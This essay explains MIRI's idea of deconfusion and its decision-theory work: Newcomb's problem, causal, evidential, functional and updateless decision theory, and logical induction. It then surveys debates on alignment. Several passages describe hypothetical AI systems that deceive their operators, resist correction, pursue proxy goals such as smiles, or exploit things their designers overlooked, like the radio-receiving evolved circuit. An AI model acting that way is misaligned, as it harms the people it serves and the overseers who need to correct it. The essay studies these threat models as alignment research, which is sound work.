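# Deconfusion: MIRI's case for foundational research in decision theory

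## MIRI, decision theory and Newcomb's problem

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its researchers came to see such systems as a likely cause of catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. For years they put much of their effort into decision theory, the study of what makes one available choice better than another. They worked in particular on puzzles where a predictor guesses what someone will choose and puts money in boxes accordingly. In MIRI's 2018 research update, Nate Soares wrote that this strategy makes little sense without the idea he called deconfusion, which is roughly work that makes it possible to think about a subject without repeatedly saying things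 that turn out to be nonsense.

MIRI feared that a machine could be dangerous without malice or ambition. Its first research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), started from the observation that more resources help with nearly any goal. People already use many of the resources within reach, so a system much cleverer than its operators would, for most goals it might have, gain by taking those resources, deceiving the operators and resisting their attempts to correct it. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. To help with this task, Soares and Fallenstein proposed mathematical research, called agent foundations, on what reasoning, deciding and pursuing a goal are. The research covered decision theory and three other topics: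 how an agent can model a world that it is part of, how it should handle uncertainty about facts of logic, and how it can reason about agents smarter than itself.

Decision theory entered the institute's work before that 2014 agenda. According to the online *Timeline of decision theory*, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* appeared on 13 August 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky had started that February. Within a week, Yudkowsky outlined his own theory in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), and the institute published the full version as his *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presented a successor to the timeless theory. In 2018, Soares listed this family of theories among the conceptual advances to which MIRI had contributed.

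### Expected utility

The theories in this dispute start from the same rule, which is to maximize expected utility. An agent, meaning anything that chooses, lists the outcomes that might follow from each possible act. For each act, it multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the products. It then chooses the act with the highest total.

Suppose someone offers a ticket for $4 that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads. Buying the ticket leaves the agent $6 better off half the time and $4 worse off half the time, so the expected gain is 0.5 × $6 − 0.5 × $4 = $1. Declining is worth nothing either way, and the agent should buy. (Utility measures how much the agent values an outcome, and few people value a second million as much as the first. Yudkowsky and Soares set this aside by letting one dollar stand for one unit of utility, and the sums below do the same.)

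In symbols, leaving out whatever the agent has observed beforehand, the expected utility of an act *a* is

$$EU(a) = \sum_{j} P(a \hookrightarrow o_j)\, U(o_j)$$

where each *o* is a possible outcome and *U* gives its value. The hooked arrow is where the trouble lies. It stands for a counterfactual, a statement of what would happen if an agent did something, including something it will not in fact do. For the coin ticket, nobody needs to ask what the arrow means. The coin does not respond to the purchase, and buying the ticket is no sign of how the coin will land, so the probability of heads is one half on any reading. Yudkowsky and Soares, following the philosopher James Joyce, treat the rival decision theories as rival readings of the arrow. All of them multiply and add in the same way.

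### The boxes and the predictor

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case where the readings lead to different choices, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues in 1969. An agent stands before a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor, who has been right 99% of the time in such cases, has already predicted the agent's choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. By the time the agent chooses, nothing can change what the box holds.

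| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Yudkowsky's version, the predictor is a superintelligence from another galaxy that has played a thousand games without a mistake. The problem depends mainly on the predictor's guess matching the choice, even though the choice does not cause the guess. The alien and its perfect record matter little, as the arithmetic will show. A Newcomb-like problem is any decision in which something in the world depends on how the agent decides, other than through the effects of the act.

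### The evidential answer

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good the news is that one has performed them. On this reading the arrow is an ordinary conditional probability: the chance of the outcome, given that the agent takes the act. An agent who learns that it has taken only the opaque box has excellent news, because the predictor very probably saw this coming and filled the box. With a 99% predictor, the two acts come out as follows:

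- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990 = $11,000

So an agent who follows EDT leaves the clear box behind, and by a wide margin.

EDT favors taking one box even when the predictor is much less accurate. Let *p* be the predictor's accuracy, the same for both choices. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000*p* dollars, and taking both is worth 1,001,000 × (1 − *p*) + 1,000*p*, or 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*. The two values are equal when *p* = 0.5005, so EDT favors one box above an accuracy of 50.05% and two boxes below it. If the predictor tosses a coin, taking both boxes is worth $501,000, compared with $500,000 for one. At an accuracy of 51%, taking one box is worth $510,000, compared with $491,000 for both.

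The threshold is so close to 50% because the guaranteed money is so small compared with the possible money. With $500,000 in the clear box, the same calculation gives a threshold of 75%. Readers who object to an infallible predictor can therefore imagine a shrewd acquaintance who does a little better than chance, and EDT still recommends leaving the $1,000.

An EDT agent that is already certain it will take both boxes gives one-boxing a probability of zero. Probabilities conditional on a zero-probability event are undefined, so the agent cannot work out what to expect if it one-boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim that EDT one-boxes to agents that initially give each act a nonzero probability.

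### The causal answer

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would cause. The predictor made her guess before the agent began to deliberate, and nothing the agent does now can add money to the opaque box or remove it. Let *q* be the probability that the box is full. The agent may think *q* is high or low, but it must use the same *q* for both acts, since neither act has any effect on it:

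- One box: 1,000,000*q*
- Two boxes: 1,001,000*q* + 1,000 × (1 − *q*) = 1,000,000*q* + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by exactly $1,000, whatever *q* is. The same conclusion follows without any probabilities. If the opaque box is full, the choice is between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000. If it is empty, the choice is between $1,000 and nothing. Philosophers call this a dominance argument because one act does better in every state of the world that the agent cannot affect. On the causal theorist's behalf, Yudkowsky imagines that the opaque box has no back and that a friend standing behind it can see inside but cannot signal. Whether she sees a million dollars or nothing, two boxes contain $1,000 more than one.

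Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, explain how to turn the causal reading into a procedure using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal graphs, which connect variables with arrows from causes to effects. To work out what an act would bring about, the agent finds the point in the graph that represents its act, deletes every arrow leading into it, sets it to the act under consideration and recomputes everything downstream. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's disposition is upstream of both the act and the prediction. Deleting the arrow from disposition to act removes the only link between the act and the prediction, so the agent calculates the same chance of a full box for either choice.

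Suppose an agent follows CDT and knows itself well enough to expect that it will take both boxes. It then puts the chance that the opaque box is full at 1%. Taking both boxes is worth $11,000 under both CDT and EDT, but taking one box is worth $10,000 under CDT and $990,000 under EDT. The theories therefore differ, by $980,000, only about the value of the act the agent is not going to perform.

In the story, agents who take one box usually leave with a million dollars and agents who take both usually leave with a thousand. One-boxers think this is enough to show that taking one box is rational. Causal decision theorists, as Yudkowsky reports them, reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people, as if someone had offered a fortune to anyone who believes that the sky is green. On their view, the two-boxer took all the money that was available and the one-boxer gave up $1,000.

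### Functional and updateless decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) is one of two further theories that came out of the work at MIRI and on LessWrong. It ranks the possible outputs of an agent's decision procedure, taking into account every place where that procedure is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of the agent to two working calculators given the same sum. Anyone who imagines one showing a different answer has to imagine the other showing it too. In terms of Pearl's graphs, the agent intervenes on the output of its decision procedure, one step before the act, so a change there affects both the act and the prediction.

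In Newcomb's problem this gives $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, the same figures as EDT. The theories differ in another standard case, the smoking lesion, where smoking is harmless but a lesion in the arteries causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. On the simple version of EDT the agent refrains, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Agents who follow CDT or FDT smoke, because their choice doesn't affect whether they have the lesion and, unlike the predictor, the lesion contains no model of what they will decide. Some philosophers have refined EDT so that it too permits smoking, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that the refined versions also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

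Updateless decision theory (UDT) grew out of Dai's post. An agent following it picks the policy that looks best given its prior beliefs, before taking any observations into account. A policy assigns an act to everything the agent might observe. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) find two separable ideas in the theory: choosing policies instead of single acts, and asking what would follow if the agent's algorithm, rather than its body, did something different.

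Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in 2009, shows what the first idea adds. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks the agent for $100. On tails, she pays the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid the $100 on heads. The coin has landed heads, and the agent knows it. Paying now gains the agent nothing, and as LessWrong's entry on updateless decision theory points out, agents who follow CDT or EDT refuse at this point, even though they would have seen the value of agreeing before the toss. If the predictor makes no mistakes, the expected value before the toss is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 for a policy of paying and $0 for a policy of refusing, so an agent who follows UDT pays.

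FDT and UDT differ little. Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a choice among acts for simplicity, but in the version they prefer, the agent chooses among policies, as in UDT. Both theories depend on knowing what else would be different if a given procedure had a different output. The description of Newcomb's problem supplies this information, but Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for working it out, and call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

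## What MIRI meant by deconfusion

In MIRI's 2018 update, which several staff members wrote together, Soares described deconfusion as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". The nonsense is accidental because the person talking it doesn't notice. Better concepts put an end to it, and Soares added that people can pass these concepts on. Someone who learns them doesn't have to repeat the work of finding them.

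### Infinity, electromagnetism and AI risk

Soares's main example is infinity. At ten he wondered how 8 + ∞ could still be ∞, since subtracting ∞ from both sides would give 8 = 0. In his view, the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. By the time he was twenty the confusion was gone, although he didn't consider himself as good a mathematician as Georg Cantor, who founded the modern theory of infinite sets in the nineteenth century.

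Cantor's central idea was that two collections have the same size if their members pair off with none left over. If we add eight new objects to the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, the larger collection still pairs off with the original numbers. The new objects pair with 0 to 7, and each old number *n* pairs with *n* + 8, so 8 + ∞ = ∞ is true. The trouble comes from subtraction, because the answer depends on which members we remove. Removing all the numbers leaves nothing, removing those from 8 upward leaves eight, and removing the even ones leaves infinitely many, yet the removed collections all have the same size. So ∞ − ∞ has no single value, and a student who understands why can stop looking for one.

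Soares also gives examples of people whose ideas made sense but weren't in a form that other researchers could take over accurately. By his account, the physicist Michael Faraday had mostly correct intuitions about electromagnetism but could convey them only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read this work and expressed it in what Soares counts as three lines of equations (textbooks usually print four). Soares tells a similar story about Archimedes, who did useful work in calculus many centuries before anyone made it teachable. He argues that both fields began to advance quickly once the ideas could be passed on accurately.

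The last example is the discussion of AI risk itself. Soares wrote that in 1998, conversations about the dangers of AI tended to repeat the same points without progress, and people who later became serious thinkers on the subject said things that now sound confused. They said that intelligence was an incoherent concept, that the economy was already superintelligent, or that someone could just unplug the machine. Another argument was that people are Turing-complete, meaning that with enough paper and patience they could carry out any computation a computer can, so nothing could be dangerously smarter than they are. This ignores speed, because a person who needs a million years to work out an opponent's plan is not safe from it. Soares thought that by 2018 a 14-year-old could avoid these confusions by reading *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He also believed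 that machine learning researchers began to take the danger seriously only after the main people warning about it had clarified their own concepts.

This example is weaker than infinity because people still disagree about the answers. Soares's list of confused remarks includes the idea that an AI smart enough to kill everyone would also be smart enough to see that it shouldn't. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) reports a similar argument that the psychologist Steven Pinker made in 2018, the year of Soares's update. Pinker argued that an AI intelligent enough to cause a catastrophe would also understand the nuances of the goals people had given it. He may be mistaken without being incoherent, and Soares does not separate the old remarks that made no sense from those he thought were false.

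### What counts as a result

Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member and president of the Center for Applied Rationality, said that without the concept of deconfusion, MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane". She noted that MIRI got excited about a result called logical induction, and even worried about whether it was safe to release, although it contained only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. Because she had the concept, she thought MIRI was working directly on the critical problem. Soares quoted her and agreed.

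Logical induction is therefore a good example of what MIRI counted as a result. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) addresses logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not yet worked out. Someone who hasn't computed the 87,653rd digit of π might sensibly give a 10% chance that it is a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because a statement can't be less probable than another statement that implies it. If the digit is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

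Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Traders buy and sell shares while a slow process proves theorems. The logical induction criterion is, roughly, that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and a limit on possible losses can make unlimited profits. Suppose the price of "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" stayed at 30 cents however large *n* became. If a tenth of the digits are sevens, a trader who sells these shares collects 30 cents for each and pays out 10 cents on average, gaining an average of 20 cents a share for as long as the trading lasts. The criterion rules this out, so if the late digits are hard to predict, the price has to settle near 10 cents.

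They found an algorithm that meets the criterion and proved that the criterion implies many other desirable properties. For example, the probabilities become logically consistent in the limit, and the algorithm can assign probabilities to claims about its own beliefs without the usual paradoxes of self-reference. They also called their account "ultimately impractical". The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only in the long run or in the limit.

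Soares didn't see this as an objection. Machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction or functional decision theory, and he didn't expect them to. He was excited because a few years earlier MIRI's researchers couldn't write down any theory of how to assign sane-looking probabilities to mathematical facts, even in principle, and now they could. He valued the logical induction paper as evidence of that change, more than for any particular algorithm or theorem in it. The paper also gave him a clue about why people use words like "probably" when they talk about unproved conjectures.

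Garrabrant and colleagues trace attempts on the problem back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950 and discuss several later proposals, including one from 2013 that had no computable approximation. Their own advance was a computable method that met many of the requirements at once. Given this earlier work, the advance was a smaller step than going from nothing to something, but still a clear one.

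### Solving, formalizing and explicating

Deconfusion differs from solving a problem. Logical induction, for example, does not give engineers quick, reliable probabilities for mathematical conjectures. Deconfusion can also succeed by showing that a question has no answer, as Cantor's theory does for ∞ − ∞. In a 2016 remark that Rice and Manheim quote, Yudkowsky expected most of the benefit of such research to come from stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they are open.

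Deconfusion is also different from formalizing, although Soares's historical examples all end in mathematics. In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, Adam Shimi (2021), an alignment researcher who trained in theoretical computer science, describes how a researcher can formalize without deconfusing. Tired of muddy discussion, the researcher writes down a quick mathematical definition and studies it without checking that it fits the idea it was meant to capture. Shimi admits he did this with goal-directedness until his colleague John Wentworth pointed it out. He also warns against adopting mathematicians' tastes, because he values accuracy in a definition over elegance. In his experience, most deconfusion needs only basic objects such as graphs and probability distributions. He gives philosophers and social scientists the opposite advice because he thinks they formalize too little.

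In philosophy, deconfusion most closely resembles what Rudolf Carnap called explication, which he defined in 1950 as turning an inexact, prescientific concept into an exact one. He required the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. In *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015) argue that similarity and fruitfulness are in tension. Cantor's notion of size illustrates this. It implies that there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, which contradicts the ordinary idea that a whole is bigger than its part, but mathematicians gained a great deal by adopting it.

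Cantor's work fits the descriptions of both explication and deconfusion, but explication replaces a concept already in use, whereas someone who needs deconfusion can't talk sense about a topic and may not yet know which concept is at fault. Carnap also gave standards for judging the replacement. Soares's definition requires only that people stop talking nonsense, so using it depends on someone being able to recognize nonsense.

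### Four arguments for agent foundations

Defining deconfusion doesn't explain how it would make an AI system safer. Rice and Manheim reviewed writing by supporters and critics of agent foundations and found four different arguments for the research, which they call incidental utility, deconfusion, precise specification and prediction. People on both sides often didn't make clear which one they meant.

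Incidental utility is the easiest to defend. On this argument, agent foundations teaches people something useful for AI safety, and nobody has to show that it is more useful than other research. Rice and Manheim's example is Wei Dai, whose 2009 post led to updateless decision theory. In *On the purposes of decision theory research* (2019), Dai explained why he was still interested in the subject although he didn't expect anyone to solve it definitively:

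- It could help people understand how an AI might fail because of a flawed decision procedure.
- It could provide evidence about what rationality is, and about whether philosophy can make real progress.
- It could help with related puzzles such as free will and logical uncertainty.
- It could put human rationality on firmer foundations.

When a commenter objected that other kinds of research could do much of this too, Dai replied that he hadn't meant to rank decision theory above anything else. Even this modest argument can fail if the research does harm. Rice and Manheim note that Dai had earlier stopped working on decision theory, partly because he worried that it might speed up AI capabilities more than safety.

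Supporters of the deconfusion argument hold that people have no hope of aligning very capable AI systems while they remain so confused about agency, and that clearer thinking would help them foresee, detect and fix safety problems. Deconfusion doesn't require an exact theory. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, wrote in 2018 that he didn't believe in a true rationality or a true decision theory "out there in the world", and that he worked on agent foundations because he was still confused even after granting this.

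Critics have raised two objections to this argument. Richard Ngo pointed out that research on machine learning safety also makes people less confused, so agent foundations may not be the best way to reduce confusion. Rohin Shah argued that too many steps lie between a clearer idea of agency and a safe system. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels of theory or engineering on top of it, as physicists and engineers do with mechanics. An imprecise theory is more like a good analogy, which helps only locally. If agent foundations yields only imprecise theories, Shah doubts they will be much use to anyone building AI.

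The arguments from precise specification and prediction both require a precise theory, but they put it to different uses. Under precise specification, researchers use the theory to build an agent from the ground up, knowing how it reasons. Under prediction, they use it to work out roughly what any agent will do, including one that somebody else has trained by methods nobody understands. Rice and Manheim express the contrast in logical notation. Let *P*(*x*) mean that people can understand and predict, to a satisfactory degree, how the AI system *x* will act. Then the two goals are a theory that makes true

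$$\exists x\, P(x) \quad \text{(precise specification)} \qquad\qquad \forall x\, P(x) \quad \text{(prediction)}$$

The formula on the left requires only that people can understand some system, so designers may discard every design they find opaque and keep the one they understand. But the theory then protects people only if whoever builds the first very capable AI uses that design. The formula on the right requires that people can understand every system, whoever builds it and however they do it, which would be far more useful but is far harder to achieve.

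Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for prediction, although some critics seemed to attribute that view to MIRI. Wentworth does aim for prediction. He compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, which in principle adds nothing to quantum mechanics but lets physicists predict things they could never calculate from first principles. Demski has said he expects people will eventually be able to build agents from the ground up, which is closer to precise specification.

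Soares's own case is the deconfusion argument, so showing that no exact theory of rationality exists would not refute it. But a defender who gives up on exactness has to answer Shah by explaining how ideas that are clearer but still inexact change what engineers build.

### Telling deconfusion from the feeling of it

Shimi describes an experience familiar to people who do this work, in which an argument suddenly seems to clarify everything. Then a colleague finds a flaw in it, or the two of them discover that they disagree about the terms, and the point becomes either trivially right or trivially wrong. The feeling of understanding is therefore poor evidence of actual understanding, even for the person who has it.

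Outsiders have less evidence of progress. Soares admitted that for the moment people had to judge MIRI's progress "mostly via abstract arguments", with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding let anyone do. He added that such results usually sound obvious once stated, and apologized that his academic papers poorly explained what he had been confused about. In the same update he announced that MIRI would keep most of its new results private by default, and conceded that donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.

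One check that doesn't depend on MIRI's cooperation is to look for a word that has two meanings in the same argument. John Maxwell did this with "optimization" in a comment on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a LessWrong post that linked to the update. He noted that in machine learning the word nearly always means finding the highest or lowest value of a function. MIRI used it for that and also for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences, and he doubted that the two had much in common. Soares had acknowledged that he would need to be careful to avoid nonsense if someone pressed him to explain the word. Another commenter, Ben Pace, asked whether the idea of deconfusion might be confused about where such insights come from. Looking for double meanings can expose a confusion, but an argument that passes could still be false.

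A stricter check is to try a concept on several unrelated problems. Commenting on Shimi's post, Wentworth recommended formalizing an idea for one use at a time and then trying to unify the results, a method he compared to triangulation. He generally didn't expect a good outcome from fewer than three uses. He picks uses that feel as different as possible, which guards against a definition that works only because its author tailored it to one case.

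Logical induction does rather well by this standard. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew what would count as a satisfactory solution, so they collected requirements that different people had proposed over decades and showed that many of them follow from its single criterion about traders. This is better evidence than a feeling that the idea has clicked, because the proofs could have failed.

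Soares's loose wording seems to remain the usual definition. LessWrong's *Deconfusion* page, which collects posts on the subject and was last edited in May 2026, still uses his definition from 2018. The latest post it lists with a title about method is Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022). Later titles, such as *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* (2025), are mostly about particular topics.

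For decision theory, Dai made an argument much like Wentworth's. He thought people could see clear progress more easily there than in most of philosophy, where rival camps argue over their preferred solutions, because a decision theory has to handle so many puzzles at once. He granted in the same reply that the lack of clear evidence of progress in recent years might count against this.

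## The argument that clear concepts must come before engineering

Someone could grant that MIRI's researchers were becoming less confused and still ask why this should matter to the people who build AI. Soares gave most of an answer in 2018, and other writing from the institute fills in the rest. The argument has five premises:

1. People will have to aim a very capable AI system precisely.
2. Their present concepts of optimization and aiming are too confused to say what that would mean.
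3. They can build such a system anyway, without better concepts.
4. They cannot rely on trial and error to correct the first one.
5. Theoretical research can supply the concepts in time.

The argument needs the claim that people can build a very capable system without first clarifying these concepts. If they could not, the concepts would be clear before the danger arose. The argument also needs the claim about trial and error, because engineers who could safely watch a badly aimed system fail and then repair it would not need theory in advance. This is the argument from deconfusion, one of four arguments that Rice and Manheim distinguish.

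### How much precision aiming takes

Soares expects very capable AI to optimize the world very strongly, and he thinks that the stronger the optimization, the more precisely researchers must aim it at the problem they mean. In Yudkowsky's example of what could go wrong, programmers want an AI to make people happy, but its actual goal is to produce smiles. While the programmers are watching, the AI does make people happy, because it has no other way to make them smile. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiles directly, it fills the universe with smiling faces.

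He used this example on 27 October 2013, when he and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, met three critics of the institute's strategy. The critics were Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, a Stanford biophysicist who now heads the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements and an edited transcript.

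Steinhardt said that the AI in the example seemed extraordinarily dysfunctional. Amodei added that to get smiles, the system would need a detailed model of what makes people smile, and he found it strange that such a system would have such a brittle goal. Yudkowsky replied that the AI understands the difference between happiness and a smile. He said the programmers had misunderstood the AI, because they knew only that it had behaved well so far and couldn't see what it was trying to achieve.

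Yudkowsky and Amodei also disagreed about how values differ from beliefs. A system that believes things fall upward soon makes predictions that fail, and its healthy parts can detect the faulty one. In Yudkowsky's phrase, "reality bites back". Nothing similar happens when a tenth of a system's values are wrong, since events don't contradict a preference. Amodei suggested that many potentially dangerous AIs would misunderstand the world badly enough to fail first, so safety and competence might go together. Yudkowsky agreed that the two were correlated, but only because a system has to work in order to be safe, and an unsafe system can still work.

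Another objection is that aiming an AI system may not take much precision. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that even a vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they would not approve of being killed. He thought a very wide range of interpretations of human preferences around the right one would be good enough. In his view, a system with any of these interpretations would ask its users what to do and avoid manipulating them, and they could steer it from there. Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, relied on this argument when he assessed agent foundations in 2017.

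Yudkowsky had already given a partial answer in 2013, when Steinhardt said that an AI would form the concepts people care about just to predict people. Yudkowsky replied that the concept a system needs to predict approval covers everything that makes people approve, including all the ways of fooling them. This is a serious difficulty for a system that searches hard for approval, but less serious for one that only avoids what people would obviously reject, which is all Christiano asks for at the start.

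Replying to Dewey, Soares wrote that he expected the code of such a system to contain plenty of trivial flaws, and that nobody had to prove it safe before running it. He worried instead about early choices that look small but turn out to be very hard to undo. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. A program that misses the marker can read or overwrite memory it should leave alone, and the choice was still causing security holes decades later.

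### Why Soares thought the concepts were confused

Soares illustrated his own confusion about optimization and aiming with Deep Blue, which plays chess, and AlphaGo, which plays Go. He thought nobody needed to worry about either program taking over the world, even on an implausibly large computer, partly because both reason about a board. Some difficulties of alignment therefore seem to begin only when a system reasons about the real world.

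But Soares couldn't say what reasoning about the real world was. It can't require the system to consider a correct description of the world among its possibilities, because ancient people reasoned well without knowing that physics has equations. Perhaps it means having an internal model that represents all of reality in miniature, but then Soares couldn't explain why a hunter-gatherer's beliefs about a forest full of spirits should count as such a model when a chessboard does not. He suspected that the questions were confused, and concluded that nobody could yet state the alignment problem precisely.

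Dewey agreed that CDT and the other existing formal accounts were unsatisfying descriptions of how an AI should reason, for most or all of the reasons MIRI gave. But he doubted whether better formal accounts would help anyone build a safe system. Soares's difficulty with the chessboard shows that a concept is missing, but engineers will need that concept only if aiming takes more precision than Christiano supposed.

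### The argument from evolution

The danger Soares describes arises only if people can build very capable systems they do not understand, and he took the human brain as proof that this is possible. Natural selection favors genes that leave more copies of themselves, and it produced general intelligence without a plan of a brain or a theory of thinking.

Natural selection favored whatever spread genes, but people don't set out to spread their genes. They want things that used to go along with doing so, and they now satisfy these wants with ice cream, video games and birth control. Soares feared a similar result from gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the network to improve its score. The network might end up pursuing something other than its intended target that merely went along with a good score during training.

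The single example of evolution is enough to show that intelligence can arise without anyone understanding it. It is much weaker evidence about how far the goals of trained systems will stray, partly because engineers can examine a network during training and change the training if they dislike what they find. In the 2013 discussion, Yudkowsky gave brains as an example of something that had worked millions of times and then went wrong when it encountered high-fructose corn syrup. Steinhardt replied that people outside their ancestral environment "don't go that haywire". Yudkowsky thought it more important that people, unlike the AI he had in mind, can barely modify themselves.

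### Taylor's five steps

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, restated the worry in 2017. She called reasoning "top-level" if a system's designers understand how it works, usually because they chose the algorithm. "Subsystem" reasoning arises inside some part of the system, such as a trained network, and by default the designers don't understand it. In AlphaGo, the top level includes the search through possible moves and the method of learning from games the program plays against itself. The subsystem reasoning happens inside the network that proposes moves.

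Her argument concerns what she called good consequentialist reasoning. People do this when they predict how a complicated situation will develop or carry out a plan that takes years. It also concerns pivotal acts, meaning actions big enough to settle how the arrival of powerful AI turns out. In slightly simplified form, the steps are:

1. The first AI systems capable of pivotal acts will use good consequentialist reasoning.
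2. If AI development continues on its default path, this reasoning will not appear at the top level.
3. It will therefore appear in subsystems that the designers don't understand.
4. Reasoning of this sort will come with what is in some sense a random goal, which will not match human interests.
5. The default path will therefore lead to powerful systems with the wrong goals, and so to catastrophe.

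MIRI proposed to find the core of good reasoning through theory and then get people to build AI around it, so that the important reasoning happens where designers can see it. Taylor noted that this would not be a full solution, since someone would still have to give that reasoning the right objective.

Soares corrected her on one point. She had written that MIRI hoped to discover a simple core of good reasoning, which readers could take to mean that nobody could build a highly capable system without knowing it. Soares did think that good reasoning has a short description, which others dispute, but he expected people to reach dangerous levels of capability without knowing it. He thought those who knew it would be better placed to build systems whose reasoning happens in "transparent boxes rather than black boxes". He said he would have been noticeably less worried if he had believed that capability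 required this understanding.

Taylor also admitted that nobody had clearly argued for MIRI's particular topics as the right way to study good reasoning. Someone could instead study, for example, how to train systems that learn by building a model of their surroundings. She thought the focus on problems like decision theory rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly at the time. So even if all five premises are true, they support some kind of foundational research but do not by themselves justify a focus on Newcomb's problem.

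Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor prompted her to write down the argument, was most skeptical of its starting point. He expected that the first systems capable of pivotal acts would reason about consequences only within certain domains, as AlphaGo does with moves in Go. He was still concerned, because such a system could do great damage in a broad enough domain, but he suggested that researchers pay attention to how broad a system's domain is. He was also unsure that the goals would be random, since selection for good performance ought to push them toward something reasonable. Taylor replied that selection might not constrain goals much, because systems with quite different ultimate goals have similar reasons to perform well.

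Christiano accepted that the important reasoning might be opaque and proposed to align it anyway. In Dewey's sketch of this family of approaches, developers train a system to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or that people approve of when they see them. To reach a very harmful decision, the system would have to go through a series of steps that people had endorsed. Developers would also train it to notice unfamiliar situations, act cautiously in them, and check with people more often. Dewey thought this direction was much closer to existing AI research than agent foundations was, and that there was about a 75% chance it was more promising. He acknowledged that learned rules of reasoning might be much harder to align in very powerful systems, and that parts of MIRI's work, such as logical uncertainty, might be necessary.

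### The radio circuit and the limits of testing

In *MIRI's Approach*, a post for the institute's 2015 fundraiser, Soares used a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell to show why testing a system might not be enough when its designers don't fully understand it. Bird and Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, and used a genetic algorithm to design it. Such an algorithm tries many candidates, keeps those that score best, and mixes and alters them to make the next batch.

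Oscillator designers rely on capacitors, which store electric charge. One of the algorithm's solutions did not use the capacitors. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver, picked up an oscillating signal from a nearby computer and amplified it. The circuit produced the right output, but it would not have worked in a room without the computer.

Soares then imagined that Bird and Layzell had tested their method on a simulated circuit board. They would have simulated the properties they thought relevant, but not the tracks' ability to pick up radio signals, so no amount of testing on the simulated board would have revealed it. Soares called testing essential but insufficient, and said that designers of a very capable system also need to understand how its search works and why they should expect it to find only acceptable solutions.

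The circuit is good evidence that a search can exploit something its designers overlooked. But Bird and Layzell's design ran on a real board, where people could discover the trick, and it did no harm. MIRI's premise about trial and error also needs the claim that people may be unable to recover from the first serious failure of a very capable system. Dewey accepted this for some systems, agreeing that they could reach a point after which nobody could intervene.

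In 2013 Yudkowsky had made a more general point about testing. After 1,000 draws from a well-mixed barrel without a failure, he would happily trust the next draw to have less than one chance in a thousand of failing. (Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate, puts the chance of a failure after *n* successes at 1/(*n* + 2), or 1 in 1,002 here.) The estimate assumes the next draw comes from the same barrel. A system that has become far more capable, or has rewritten its own code, is in circumstances its earlier tests did not sample.

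Steinhardt answered that the world changes constantly for any system that acts in it. A system that couldn't cope with change would never reach even subhuman intelligence, so he didn't see why the change to superintelligence should be a different kind of problem. Yudkowsky agreed that the problems were similar at a deep enough level, and said that this was why there was any hope. He didn't expect a series of gradually worsening AI disasters that people could plot on a chart and learn from, and said he would be much more optimistic if he did.

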